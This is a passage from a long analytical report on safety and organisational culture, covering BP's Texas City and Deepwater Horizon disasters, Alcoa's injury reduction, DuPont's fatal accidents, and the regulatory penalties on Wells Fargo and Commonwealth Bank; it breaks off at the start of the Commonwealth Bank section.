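On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into a drum with an open stack and shot out of the top. The vapour caught fire, probably from an idling truck. Fifteen people died, all of them contractors in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

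The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes years of missed chances to prevent the explosion. The stack was a 1950s design that had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, but BP chose a cheaper option.

The Texas City refinery had been short of money since the 1990s, when it belonged to Amoco. Its capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and its maintenance spending fell by 41% over much of the same period. After merging with Amoco, BP told its businesses to cut costs by another 25%. The head of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. In late 2004 BP asked for a further 25% cut, and the head of Texas City got less than half of that money restored.

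Managers knew that the refinery was dangerous. An internal study in 2002 counted more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years and warned of a major accident. Consultants surveyed the staff in late 2004 and found them exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 said that someone was likely to be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

### How injury rates misled BP

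BP's executives considered intervening at Texas City but, according to the Chemical Safety Board, held back because the refinery's injury rate had improved. In July 2004 the site's managers had told the head of BP's refining business that the rate was the best ever. Three workers died there that year, yet BP raised the site's bonuses.

The injury rate covered accidents such as falls, not the leaks and failing equipment that process safety is meant to control. A programme in which employees watched each other work produced 48,000 observations in 2004, but few of them concerned equipment or managers' decisions. Annual leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In 2003 the refinery stopped counting the completion of process-safety tasks towards bonuses, and the share completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

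The consultants thought managers' incentives explained part of this. Injuries counted for or against a manager immediately, but the consequences of neglected maintenance might come years later, under a different manager. Better information alone would not have solved that problem, since BP already had the leak counts.

At the Board's urging, BP commissioned the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and found serious process-safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries. But the refineries' cultures differed a good deal. Employees at Cherry Point, in Washington state, trusted their managers and spoke openly, while those at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not. The panel saw signs of improvement at Texas City and Whiting, but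 reported none at Toledo. Because all five refineries had the same chief executive, their cultures evidently depended in large part on local managers and on what BP had inherited from earlier owners.

The Board blamed cost-cutting directly, whereas the panel said it had too little information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs. The Board's evidence on Texas City is more detailed, and the panel had no mandate to find the causes of the explosion. Dittrick (2007) reported in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* that BP said it disagreed with parts of the Board's report but did not say which.

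### What BP changed after 2007

In January 2007 BP announced it would carry out the panel's recommendations, Reliable Plant reported. Tony Hayward became chief executive that May and promised to focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations. BP planned to spend an average of $1.7 billion a year on the condition of its US refineries until 2010, up from $1.2 billion in 2005. It also hired a member of the panel as an independent expert to report to the board each year on BP's progress.

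The main change was a new Operating Management System, which BP began introducing widely in 2008 and intended for all its businesses, including drilling. It required each business to list its main hazards, compare its practices with BP's standards every year and plan how to close the gaps. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes the new system as more rigorous than the one it replaced, under which BP had asked site managers to report mainly on personal safety.

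The independent expert found that BP's refineries had met virtually all of their 2009 milestones on time, though much work remained to put the new standards into practice. But when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, reinspected Texas City, it found 439 wilful violations, as well as hazards that BP had agreed to fix after the explosion and had not. In October 2009 OSHA proposed penalties of about $87 million. BP contested them, but in August 2010 agreed to pay $50.6 million for the hazards it had not fixed, then the largest penalty in OSHA's history.

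Both accounts could be accurate, because the expert largely tracked whether BP had carried out its plans, while OSHA's inspectors checked the plant itself. The inspectors' findings mattered more to people working at Texas City. Hopkins likewise distinguishes measures of activity from measures of results.

### The blowout

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon were temporarily sealing the Macondo well. BP was in charge of the well, and the contractor Transocean owned and ran the rig. Cement at the bottom of the well failed to hold back the oil and gas. The crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed this, and gas reached the rig and exploded. Oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

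President Obama appointed a National Commission to investigate. In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, the commission called BP's safety lapses "chronic". Its examples included three accidents in two weeks at the Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, a gas leak on a North Sea platform in 2003, and a large pipeline spill in Alaska in 2006. The commission also found that BP and its contractors had made a series of time- and money-saving decisions at Macondo without fully appreciating the risks.

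The commission also blamed the industry. Halliburton supplied the cement even though the mixture had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. In a survey of its crews that Transocean commissioned a few weeks before the blowout, 46% of those questioned on the Deepwater Horizon thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The commission concluded that the root causes were systemic and might well recur without major reform.

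Other oil companies replied that BP had taken risks they would not have taken, according to Mother Jones' *BP Disaster was “Avoidable”* (2011). A federal judge gave this some support in 2014 when he found BP grossly negligent and assigned it two thirds of the fault. But Halliburton had worked on most of the world's producing deepwater wells, so its failings were a problem beyond BP. Other companies also trusted injury rates. Eighteen days before the blowout, an explosion at a Tesoro refinery in Washington state killed seven workers, weeks after the site had won a national safety award for its low injury rate.

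### Did the lessons fail to reach the drilling business?

One explanation is that BP learned from Texas City but had not yet applied the lessons offshore. The Baker Panel had examined only US refineries, and the independent expert monitored only the panel's recommendations for those refineries. The Chemical Safety Board later found that BP had planned the Macondo well with a risk process that dated from 2001 and focused on efficient drilling. The planners put the cost of a well-control problem at $1 million to $3 million because they were thinking of a lost well rather than a blowout. At that level, the process required extra precautions only "where cost beneficial", and BP added none.

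BP's newer rules called for a study of possible major accidents and of the barriers against them. The company's Gulf of Mexico business was due to align its risk management with those rules in June 2010, two months after the blowout. BP had publicly reported that the new system was in place in the Gulf by December 2009, but an employee in the drilling business told investigators that they had "just started" with it in 2010.

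Delay is only part of the explanation. In January 2010 a draft internal plan warned that the drilling business often left major hazards off its risk lists. BP completed the list for Macondo later that month without correcting the problem. The head of drilling in the Gulf had cost targets in his performance contract but no goals for process safety, and cost-cutting had reduced the 2009 operating budget by about 10%. BP's 2009 scorecard for the Gulf gave detailed injury rates but had no figures for overdue inspections or completed assessments of major accident risks. On the day of the blowout, executives were visiting the rig, partly to celebrate its excellent injury record.

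BP could have changed a scorecard or a bonus target without waiting for a new management system. Three years earlier, the panel had clearly told BP's executives that injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that Cheryl MacKenzie, who led the Board's investigation, saw an "eerie resemblance" between the two disasters. BP seems to have treated Texas City as a problem with its refineries rather than with how its leaders judged danger. Even at its refineries, BP had not finished learning the lessons of Texas City, as OSHA's inspection showed.

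It is less clear that the new system would have prevented the blowout. A better list of risks might not have helped the crew interpret a confusing pressure test that evening. BP's Gulf drilling record had also reportedly been excellent until then, so its managers had few obvious failures to learn from.

### The reform after Deepwater Horizon

Bob Dudley replaced Hayward in October 2010 and created a central safety and operational risk function. Its specialists worked within BP's operating businesses and could intervene in technical work or stop it. They reported to the central function rather than to the managers whose work they checked. NASA's safety office lacked that independence before the Columbia accident.

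Dudley also made safety the only basis for bonuses in the last quarter of 2010, and executives' bonuses continued to depend partly on safety measures, including counts of serious leaks. The board appointed Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme and served on the Baker Panel. In 2011 BP adopted rules for its Gulf wells that were stricter than the law required, including requirements for stronger shut-off equipment and laboratory tests of the cement.

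Outsiders had far more power over BP after Deepwater Horizon than after Texas City. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter and pay $4 billion in criminal penalties. The plea agreement required one monitor for process safety in the Gulf and another for ethics. The US Environmental Protection Agency barred BP from new federal contracts until March 2014, when the company accepted five years of independent audits. The ban resembled a conditional restriction, but the agency lifted it in return for BP's commitments, without first verifying several years of better performance.

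### BP's record since 2010

BP publishes counts of process-safety events, which are mainly leaks of oil, gas or chemicals. It reported 74 of the most serious kind in 2011 and 20 in 2013. Its broader count, which also includes less serious events, was 98 in 2019 and 50 in 2022. These counts are much better evidence than injury rates, and large leaks are hard to hide.

But BP also shrank. To pay for the spill, it sold about half of its oil and gas installations and pipelines, and in 2013 it sold the Texas City refinery. If serious leaks had fallen only in proportion to these sales, BP might have had about 37 in 2013 rather than 20. The comparison is rough, because the installations BP sold may have been older and leakier than those it kept. Still, it suggests that BP's operations became safer, but that much of the fall in leaks came from selling installations.

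On 20 September 2022 two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, died in a fire at the Toledo refinery in Ohio, which BP operated and had agreed to sell six weeks earlier. Flammable liquid had overflowed into a system meant for gas. While workers were draining it from a drum, it formed a vapour cloud that ignited. The Chemical Safety Board reported in 2024 that the refinery lacked adequate safeguards against such an overflow, and that thousands of alarms had overwhelmed the operators that day. Liquid had also overfilled equipment during abnormal operations at Texas City.

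The Toledo accident, which killed two people, does not cancel out a decade of fewer leaks, but it matters more than its size suggests. Toledo was one of the refineries where the Baker Panel had found too little trust and openness, and BP had known about that weakness for 15 years.

### Both reforms against the three tests

The 2007 reform failed the reporting test. The drilling business received a written warning that its risk lists omitted major hazards, but it completed the list for the Macondo well without fixing the omission. The result on costly decisions was mixed, because BP spent heavily on its refineries but cut costs in drilling, where the next disaster happened. The persistence test cannot be applied, because the blowout happened while Hayward was still in charge and the independent expert was still at work.

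The reform that began in 2010 did better. BP gave safety specialists authority over profitable operations and accepted stricter limits on its own drilling. It also needed to persuade the US government to let it keep working in the Gulf, so those decisions don't prove that its values changed. There is less evidence about reporting. Fewer leaks suggest that managers acted on problems, but they don't show whether a worried engineer could stop a job. At Toledo, nobody stopped the work in time.

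BP has partly passed the test of whether change persists. The main outside monitoring had ended by 2019 and Dudley left in early 2020, yet the number of process-safety events kept falling. BP now faces a harder test because, under pressure from the activist investor Elliott, it has been cutting billions of dollars in costs and thousands of jobs since 2025. Cost-cutting preceded both of its worst accidents, and neglected maintenance can take years to cause another.

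## How Alcoa built a safety culture and DuPont's weakened

Korean Air, Boeing and BP reformed after fatal, highly public disasters. The aluminium producer Alcoa had had no such disaster when Paul O'Neill became chief executive in 1987, but he made workers' injuries the first measure of his managers' performance. Alcoa's injury rate was still falling more than a decade after he left. Safety at the chemical company DuPont worsened. Other companies admired its safety record enough to pay for its advice, but three accidents at its plants between 2010 and 2014 killed six people.

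### What O'Neill changed

O'Neill came to Alcoa from International Paper. According to *How Paul O'Neill Fought For Safety At Alcoa* (Burkus, 2020), he told investors in 1987 that he meant to make Alcoa the safest company in America and was aiming for zero injuries. When they asked about capital ratios, he told them to look at the safety figures instead. Some investors phoned in sell orders within minutes.

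O'Neill's approach made business sense. David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, explains in MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) that Alcoa's managers could not eliminate injuries without understanding and tightly controlling how they made aluminium. That control also reduced costs and improved quality.

O'Neill made injuries hard to ignore. According to ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001), the heads of Alcoa's 26 business units had to phone him about every injury that made a worker miss a day of work. Expecting that call gave them good reason to find out quickly what had gone wrong and what the plant was doing about it. O'Neill also gave workers his home phone number. When he decided to display the names of injured employees, Alcoa's lawyers worried that this would encourage lawsuits, and he promised to pay any damages himself. EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013) reports that he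 later said nobody ever sued.

O'Neill also gave managers the resources to deal with the causes of injuries. He told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, that they could no longer use cost as an excuse for not fixing a hazard. He had the company share what it learned from each incident as it happened.

The best-known test of these rules came in 1996. Charles Duhigg recounts in *The Power of Habit* that a nun told Alcoa's shareholder meeting that fumes were making workers ill at a plant in Mexico. O'Neill found that managers there had dealt with the fumes, but that the senior executive responsible had not reported the incident to headquarters. He dismissed the executive, though the business was doing well. This must have shown other managers that good results would not excuse failing to report problems. But after nine years in charge, O'Neill still learned of the incident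 from an outsider, so his reporting system evidently had gaps.

### How far injuries fell

The usual measure is the lost-workday rate, the number of injuries per 100 workers in a year that keep someone off work. The figures below come from Alcoa or from O'Neill himself:

| Date | Alcoa | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1.86 | 5.0 |
| 1992 | about 0.8 | – |
| 2001 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| 2013 | 0.082 | – |

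Alcoa was already fairly safe for its time when O'Neill arrived. Occupational Health & Safety's *'Zero is the Right Answer,' O'Neill Declares* (2013) gives the 1987 figures above, which put Alcoa's rate at little more than a third of the national average. Some accounts nonetheless suggest that the company was dangerous before he came, and Michaels says it was struggling with safety. Strengthening a fairly safe company, as O'Neill did, is probably easier than redirecting one whose managers have learned to ignore danger.

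Injury rates were also falling across American industry. If the two US figures measure the same thing, the national rate fell by 64% between 1987 and 2001, while Alcoa's fell by 92%. If Alcoa had only matched the national decline, its 2001 rate would have been about 0.67, nearly five times its actual rate. The comparison is rough because American statistics sometimes count days on restricted duties as lost workdays and sometimes don't.

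A company can also lower its lost-workday rate without reducing injuries, by giving injured workers light tasks instead of sending them home. The Conference Board (2003), a business research group, surveyed leading American companies and found that lost-time cases fell by more than 40% between 1999 and 2002, while all recordable injuries fell by only 23%. Alcoa's managers had more reason than most to avoid recording a lost-workday case, since each one meant a call to the chief executive. But a change in how managers classified injuries is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 90% in Alcoa's rate.

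### Alcoa after O'Neill

O'Neill handed over to Alain Belda, a long-serving Alcoa executive, in 1999 and left the company at the end of 2000. Under Belda, Alcoa reported a rate of 0.121 and said that 372 of its 486 sites had gone a year without a lost workday. It had added 345 of those sites and more than 83,000 employees since 1992. Alcoa had grown largely by buying other companies, so it must have brought its safety practices to thousands of people whom O'Neill's managers had neither hired nor trained. BP, by contrast, had inherited refineries with very different cultures and did not unify them.

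The rate fell by about 40% between 2001 and September 2013, to 0.082. That was a much slower improvement than under O'Neill, but there was less room to improve, and there was no sign of relapse. Alcoa is an exception to the finding that new chief executives usually change a company's culture only modestly, and it clearly passes the persistence test for everyday injuries.

### How much of the story to believe

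Most of what people know about Alcoa's reform comes from O'Neill, his colleagues and his admirers. Harvard Business School published a teaching case about safety at Alcoa in 1991, only four years after O'Neill took charge. Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012) is an interview with Bill O'Rourke, who helped carry out the reform and then taught it to business students. The story may still be true, but few of the people who tell it had any reason to look for failures.

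The commercial part of the story is the most doubtful. Duhigg, as quoted on the blog Values Driven Achievement, says that Alcoa's annual net income was five times larger when O'Neill retired than before he arrived. A company that buys hundreds of plants will usually earn more, whatever its safety record. Better control of production may well have raised profits, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of the acquisitions and the long economic boom of the 1990s.

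The injury figures are also almost no guide to the risk of rare, large accidents, as BP learned at Texas City. At an aluminium company, these include the explosions that can happen when molten metal touches water. O'Neill's insistence on finding causes probably helped with that risk too, but injury rates can't confirm it.

Alcoa's care for its workers also did not always extend to other people. The Austin Chronicle (2002) reported on a lawsuit over air pollution from Alcoa's smelter at Rockdale, Texas. Alcoa denied breaking the law but agreed to obtain permits and planned to spend $100 million on cutting emissions. A more serious case involves the Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people in 2017. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the French firm that made the tower's cladding panels had deliberately concealed for years how dangerous they were. Alcoa owned that firm until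 2016, when it split in two. Arconic, the half that kept the firm, denies that it concealed anything.

### DuPont's reputation

DuPont began making gunpowder in 1802 and paid close attention to accidents from its early days. In 1968 it set up a business to sell its safety methods to other companies. Its best-known product was the Bradley Curve, a chart named after one of its plant managers, which shows injuries falling as a company's safety culture matures. DuPont placed its clients on the curve with a questionnaire called the Safety Perception Survey.

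Michaels, who led OSHA during the years of the accidents, did not share the high opinion of DuPont. He thought Dow, the chemical company that merged with DuPont in 2017, had the better safety operation before the merger.

### Belle, 2010

On 22 and 23 January 2010, DuPont's plant at Belle, West Virginia, had three accidents in 33 hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2011) found that DuPont had had a warning before each of them:

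- Staff discovered that about 2,000 pounds of methyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas, had escaped over five days. An alarm had gone off at the start, but it had given so many false warnings that operators ignored it.
- Oleum, a highly corrosive form of sulphuric acid, leaked from a corroded pipe. After an earlier leak DuPont had decided to inspect all such pipes regularly, but it failed to make this clear to its inspection contractors.
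- A hose burst and sprayed a worker with phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. He died the next day.

DuPont's rules required the plant to replace its phosgene hoses every 30 days, but the hoses had been in use for more than seven months. Someone had modified the maintenance software, and it no longer alerted operators when a replacement was due. Staff had found another damaged phosgene hose a few hours before the fatal accident, but nobody investigated it.

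DuPont had also passed up better protection. In 1987 one of its own experts recommended hoses made of a more resistant metal, which would cost more to buy but less in the long run. The plant never installed them. In 1988 DuPont considered spending $2 million on an enclosure around the phosgene. An official wrote that the business could perhaps afford it, but that an enclosure would have "such a small impact on safety" and set a precedent for every other highly toxic material. In 2004 a hazard study again recommended an enclosure. The plant planned to finish it by the end of 2005, but extended the deadline four times and had not built it when the hose burst. After the accident DuPont stopped using phosgene at Belle and carried out the recommendations of its own investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Board Issues Final Report on West Virginia Deadly Leak* (2011).

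In November 2010 a tank exploded at a DuPont plant near Buffalo, New York, killing a contractor who was welding on it. DuPont employees who did not know the hazards of the process had approved the work, and nobody had tested the tank for flammable gas. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2012) said its members had by then begun to wonder whether DuPont's safety culture had declined. The board suggested that DuPont's response to its recommendations would be one indication.

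In 2013 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board unanimously accepted DuPont's response to all four Buffalo recommendations and said it was "extremely pleased" with the company's new rules for welding and similar work, according to *CSB Chairman Commends DuPont for its Updated Global Hot Work Standard*. The National Safety Council also gave DuPont its award for excellence in safety that year. But the new welding rules showed only that DuPont could fix a specific fault once an investigator had identified it, and the next accident was unrelated to welding.

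### La Porte, 2014

DuPont's plant at La Porte, Texas, made an insecticide from methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical that smells of rotten cabbage. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) describes an accident there in November 2014. During a shutdown, water got into the pipe that supplied the chemical, and the mixture froze into a plug in the cold weather. Workers ran hot water over the pipe and opened valves so that the warming chemical could expand safely into a waste-gas pipe. When the plug cleared, liquid methyl mercaptan also flowed into the waste-gas pipe.

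On the night of 15 November, operators saw high pressure in the waste-gas pipe and assumed it was a familiar problem. Liquid had collected there since DuPont installed a $20 million incinerator in 2011, and the plant had workers drain the liquid by hand inside the building instead of redesigning the pipe. This time the liquid was methyl mercaptan, and about 24,000 pounds of it escaped, killing three operators and a shift supervisor.

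Staff at the plant had known about many of the weaknesses for years. A 2011 hazard study identified the risk of an icy plug, but nobody installed heating on the pipe. DuPont's auditors had criticised the building's ventilation about five years before the accident. One of the two roof fans had been out of order since June, and the other had been off since 20 October despite an "urgent" repair order, which at La Porte normally meant a repair within two or three days. The Board thought working fans probably could not have saved the four workers, so the broken fans are better evidence of neglect than of the cause of the deaths.

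The gas detectors went off only when the concentration reached 25 parts per million, well above the legal limit of 10, and they gave no warning inside the building. They triggered 32 alarms in the control room in the 17 hours before the accident. Staff attributed these to the work on the plug, and had long habitually checked for leaks by smell.

### What DuPont believed about La Porte

In 2012 the La Porte plant scored in the highest category, "World Class", on DuPont's Safety Perception Survey. The survey covered only workers' personal safety. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, DuPont's consultants had written 13 questions about process safety that clients could add. DuPont chose not to use them at its own plants. Its company standard recommended that each plant assess its process safety culture, but La Porte had never formally done so.

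Comments that employees added to the same survey were much less flattering. One supervisor wrote that the plant's passion for safety had slipped over the past ten years, and that DuPont was no longer the leader people had once thought it was. A professional employee suspected that new process safety initiatives had produced more documents and perhaps less safety. But another supervisor wrote that managers had shown that they put safety far above production. The plant did not act on the worrying comments. In July 2014, a supervisor described a "long slow slide" to a consultant the plant had hired to increase production, and said that people cared mainly about keeping the number of incidents down.

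Workers also had a financial reason to keep that number down. In 2014, each reported injury at La Porte reduced the whole group's bonus by 5%, up to a maximum reduction of 50%. The bonus scheme included no measure of process safety. Alcoa also put great weight on injuries, but there a report was supposed to bring money and attention to the hazard.

Audits did not correct the staff's view of the plant's safety. In 2007 outside auditors for a chemical industry programme approved the gas detectors because the plant had them, without asking whether they would protect anyone. DuPont's own staff spent 68 working days on regulatory audits between 2012 and 2014 and still did not get the faults fixed.

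### Cost, staffing or complacency

The Board named flawed engineering and inadequate safeguards as the causes of the release at La Porte, and traced the plant's weak safety management to a culture that did not effectively support process safety. It did not blame the plant's decline on budget cuts or a shortage of staff. Its evidence fits complacency best, since workers had grown used to the smell and the alarms, and the Board warned that low injury counts could give people false confidence. Cost was a clearer factor at Belle, where the official who argued against the enclosure in 1988 worried about the cost of having to build others elsewhere.

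That argument also raises doubts about how far DuPont had declined. In 1988, when its reputation was at its height, the company was already turning down protection against a poison gas. With more than 40 sites, it could have had three fatal accidents in five years partly through bad luck. Nobody has published figures showing whether its process safety was once better, and some of the admiration for DuPont may always have rested on its low injury rates.

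Still, DuPont probably did get worse at safety, from a starting point lower than its reputation suggested. Its La Porte plant had once been a leader in redesigning processes to make them less dangerous. The plant made well-known changes after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, according to ISHN's *CSB uncovers flaws at DuPont insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas*. Thirty years later, La Porte left an urgent repair undone for nearly a month.

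DuPont's reputation made the decline harder to see. Managers took awards, certificates and a top survey score as signs that the La Porte plant was safe, and these were more comfortable to believe than a supervisor's complaint. The Board's members were surprised to find such failures at DuPont. An outsider could have judged La Porte's safety in 2014 better from its list of overdue repairs than from DuPont's reputation.

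Alcoa may have found its culture easier to maintain because the harm it measured was common. In 2013 it had about 60,000 employees, so even a lost-workday injury rate of 0.082 meant roughly one injury a week, and each was a reminder to keep working on safety. Rare accidents don't provide such regular reminders, so managers have to keep checking the precautions against them. DuPont did not require its plants to survey their process safety culture until 2017, after it had permanently closed the La Porte unit.

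## Wells Fargo and Commonwealth Bank under regulators' penalties

DuPont could grow without proving to a regulator that its plants were safe, but in 2018 regulators placed conditions on two banks. The US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) made Commonwealth Bank of Australia hold an extra A$1 billion of capital. As with the FAA's cap on Boeing's production, each bank had to show that it had improved before its regulator would lift the restriction. Commonwealth Bank needed four years and Wells Fargo more than seven. The banks' failures harmed customers' finances rather than their lives, but in both cases bad news had not reached the people who could act on it.

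### How sales targets produced unauthorised accounts

In the late 1990s Wells Fargo's chief executive, Richard Kovacevich, told employees to get each customer to hold at least eight of the bank's products, as House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) recount. Sales targets then dominated branch work for nearly twenty years. According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with the help of a law firm, some managers phoned their subordinates several times a day to check on sales. Employees feared losing their jobs for missing a target, and some did lose them. Some employees met their targets by opening accounts customers had not asked for.

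According to Wells Fargo's own data, customers put money into about 90% of new checking and savings accounts in 2005. As the sales targets became harder to meet, the share dropped below 80% in 2012, which suggests that many customers didn't want the accounts or didn't know about them.

Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking its sales rules. Managers blamed the individuals and kept the sales targets, so their replacements faced the same pressure. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, disliked hearing negative information, and she and her risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board. The bank told its division heads to "run it like you own it", and central risk staff were reluctant to challenge them. John Stumpf, the chief executive, was reassured by good customer and employee surveys, much as BP's managers had been by injury rates.

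In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations into as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts. It later raised its estimate of possibly unauthorised accounts to about 3.5 million. The directors learned from the settlements that the bank had dismissed 5,300 employees. They were investigating a failure that happened under their own oversight, so it suited them to stress what managers had hidden. The Federal Reserve later told the board that its oversight had also fallen short.

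### A new chief executive from inside the bank

Stumpf resigned in October 2016, and the board promoted the bank's president, Tim Sloan. Sloan had worked there for 29 years and had been Tolstedt's boss since late 2015.

Around this time, Wells Fargo abolished sales goals in its branches, started basing bonuses on customer service and separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive. Its directors dismissed five senior retail banking executives and cancelled or took back more than $180 million in pay. By 2016, customers were putting money into more than 95% of new accounts. The worst of the abuse had probably ended before the Federal Reserve intervened, so the Fed's order probably didn't end it.

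Wells Fargo had also charged hundreds of thousands of customers for car insurance they did not need, a problem that abolishing branch sales goals did not fix. Scandals emerged in several other divisions too. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains that the bank had pursued growth without an effective way of managing risk across the whole company, so reports of serious failures did not reach the board.

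Sloan's managers also underestimated the work. They told investors they expected to satisfy the Federal Reserve by the end of 2018, but the Fed rejected their plans several times, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). Sloan stepped down in early 2019. He seems to have failed more because he treated a company-wide failure as a shorter, narrower job than because of his long career at the bank. An executive may struggle to see the faults of a system that promoted him, but Commonwealth Bank also chose an insider, Matt Comyn, who had run its retail bank, and he completed its reforms.

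### The Federal Reserve's order

The order of 2 February 2018 barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion of assets it held at the end of 2017. A bank's loans are among its assets, so once Wells Fargo reached the limit, it could expand one business only by shrinking another. It could still take deposits and make loans, so existing customers could bank there as before.

To escape the cap, the bank had to complete four steps:

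1. Write plans for stronger board oversight and risk management that the Federal Reserve would accept.
2. Put the plans into practice.
3. Have an outside firm review the results.
4. Satisfy the Federal Reserve, which made its own assessment.

The order also required separate reporting lines for risk staff, according to Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth* (2018). This requirement addressed the old deference to division heads. The Federal Reserve made every director sign the order, and the bank agreed to replace four of them that year. The Federal Reserve also sent letters criticising the past performance of Stumpf and a former lead director.

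### The work under Charles Scharf

Charles Scharf, who had led Visa and Bank of New York Mellon, became Wells Fargo's chief executive in October 2019. He replaced much of the senior management and hired Scott Powell to help fix the bank's regulatory problems. Unlike Sloan's team, he refused to predict when the cap would end. The bank submitted a plan in 2020, the first step the order required, and delivered the outside review in 2024.

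Regulators kept finding problems while this work was under way. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over its treatment of customers with car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, though some of that conduct predated Scharf's arrival. In September 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) found deficiencies in the bank's defences against money laundering.

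On 3 June 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap, announcing that Wells Fargo had met the conditions. The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters, senior Democrats on the two congressional banking committees, urged the Federal Reserve to reverse the decision. Their letter, which House Financial Services Committee Democrats published, cites the money-laundering case, a lawsuit over fraud on the payment network Zelle and a $35 million fine over clients' uninvested cash.

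Two of those examples are weak evidence that Wells Fargo was unusually bad. The Zelle lawsuit also named JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, and the government dropped it in March 2025. The case over uninvested cash also involved Merrill Lynch. The money-laundering case is stronger evidence, because the OCC brought it more than six years into a clean-up of the bank's controls.

Warren and Waters also complained that the Federal Reserve had justified its decision in a vague two-page order, and they asked for five years of its examination reports. Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, so outsiders see much less than the Federal Reserve does and have to trust its judgement.

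### What the cap cost

When the cap began, Wells Fargo expected it to cut that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million, Reuters reported (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*). By the time it ended, one estimate of the lost profit had reached about $39 billion. That is about $5 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the bank's 2025 profit.

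The first figure was much lower partly because it covered only one year, which gave rivals little time to pull ahead. Bank of America's assets grew 47%, from about $2.28 trillion at the end of 2017 to $3.35 trillion in 2025. If Wells Fargo had grown as fast, it would have had nearly $2.9 trillion in assets. No one knows how fast it would have grown, or how much of the extra profit it would have lost to further scandals, so the $39 billion is a rough estimate.

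Wells Fargo paid more than $5 billion in penalties and compensation over the unauthorised accounts, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*. If the larger estimate is roughly right, the cap cost the bank about that much every year.

### Since the cap ended

Wells Fargo resumed growing, but fairly slowly. Its assets reached $2.08 trillion by the end of 2025, about 7% above the old limit. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the 2018 order in March, after a second outside review and evidence that the new risk programme was effective. That left the money-laundering agreement as the bank's only public enforcement action still in force.

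Wells Fargo had faced 12 enforcement actions from the 2010s. Regulators ended most of them after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, including seven in less than five months. Regulators may have relaxed their standards under the new administration, or the bank may simply have finished a long clean-up at about that time. Politics is a weaker explanation for the end of the asset cap, because the Federal Reserve's governors voted unanimously to lift it and most were not Trump appointees.

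Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, and warned that all three would have to continue. Within months of the cap's removal, the board dropped a 2016 bylaw requiring an independent chairman so that Scharf could be both chairman and chief executive, as American Banker's *Wells Fargo to name Scharf chairman* reports. A shareholder group called the move short-sighted. Many well-run companies combine the two roles, but Wells Fargo had separated them because Stumpf had held both while the sales scandal grew.

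In April 2025 the Committee for Better Banks reported that pressure to sell was returning at Wells Fargo, and 84% of branch workers in its survey said they worried about sales goals. The committee also alleged that the bank had laid off staff in the department that receives misconduct complaints, or encouraged them to make complaints look less serious. The committee belongs to a union that is trying to organise Wells Fargo's workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer its survey. Even so, employees saw the first scandal years before the board did, so the allegations deserve an independent check.

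The bank has also been cutting costs, and it spent $612 million on severance in the last quarter of 2025. However, *Latest leadership shuffle shows Wells Fargo is in new phase* (Wack, 2026) reports that Powell is to become chief risk officer. So the executive who worked on the repairs will be responsible for maintaining them.

### Complacency at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank is Australia's largest financial institution. Its insurance arm had used an outdated definition of a heart attack, its advisers had charged for advice they never gave, and in 2017 the government's financial intelligence agency sued the bank over breaches of money-laundering law. APRA appointed three people to find out why these failures kept happening.

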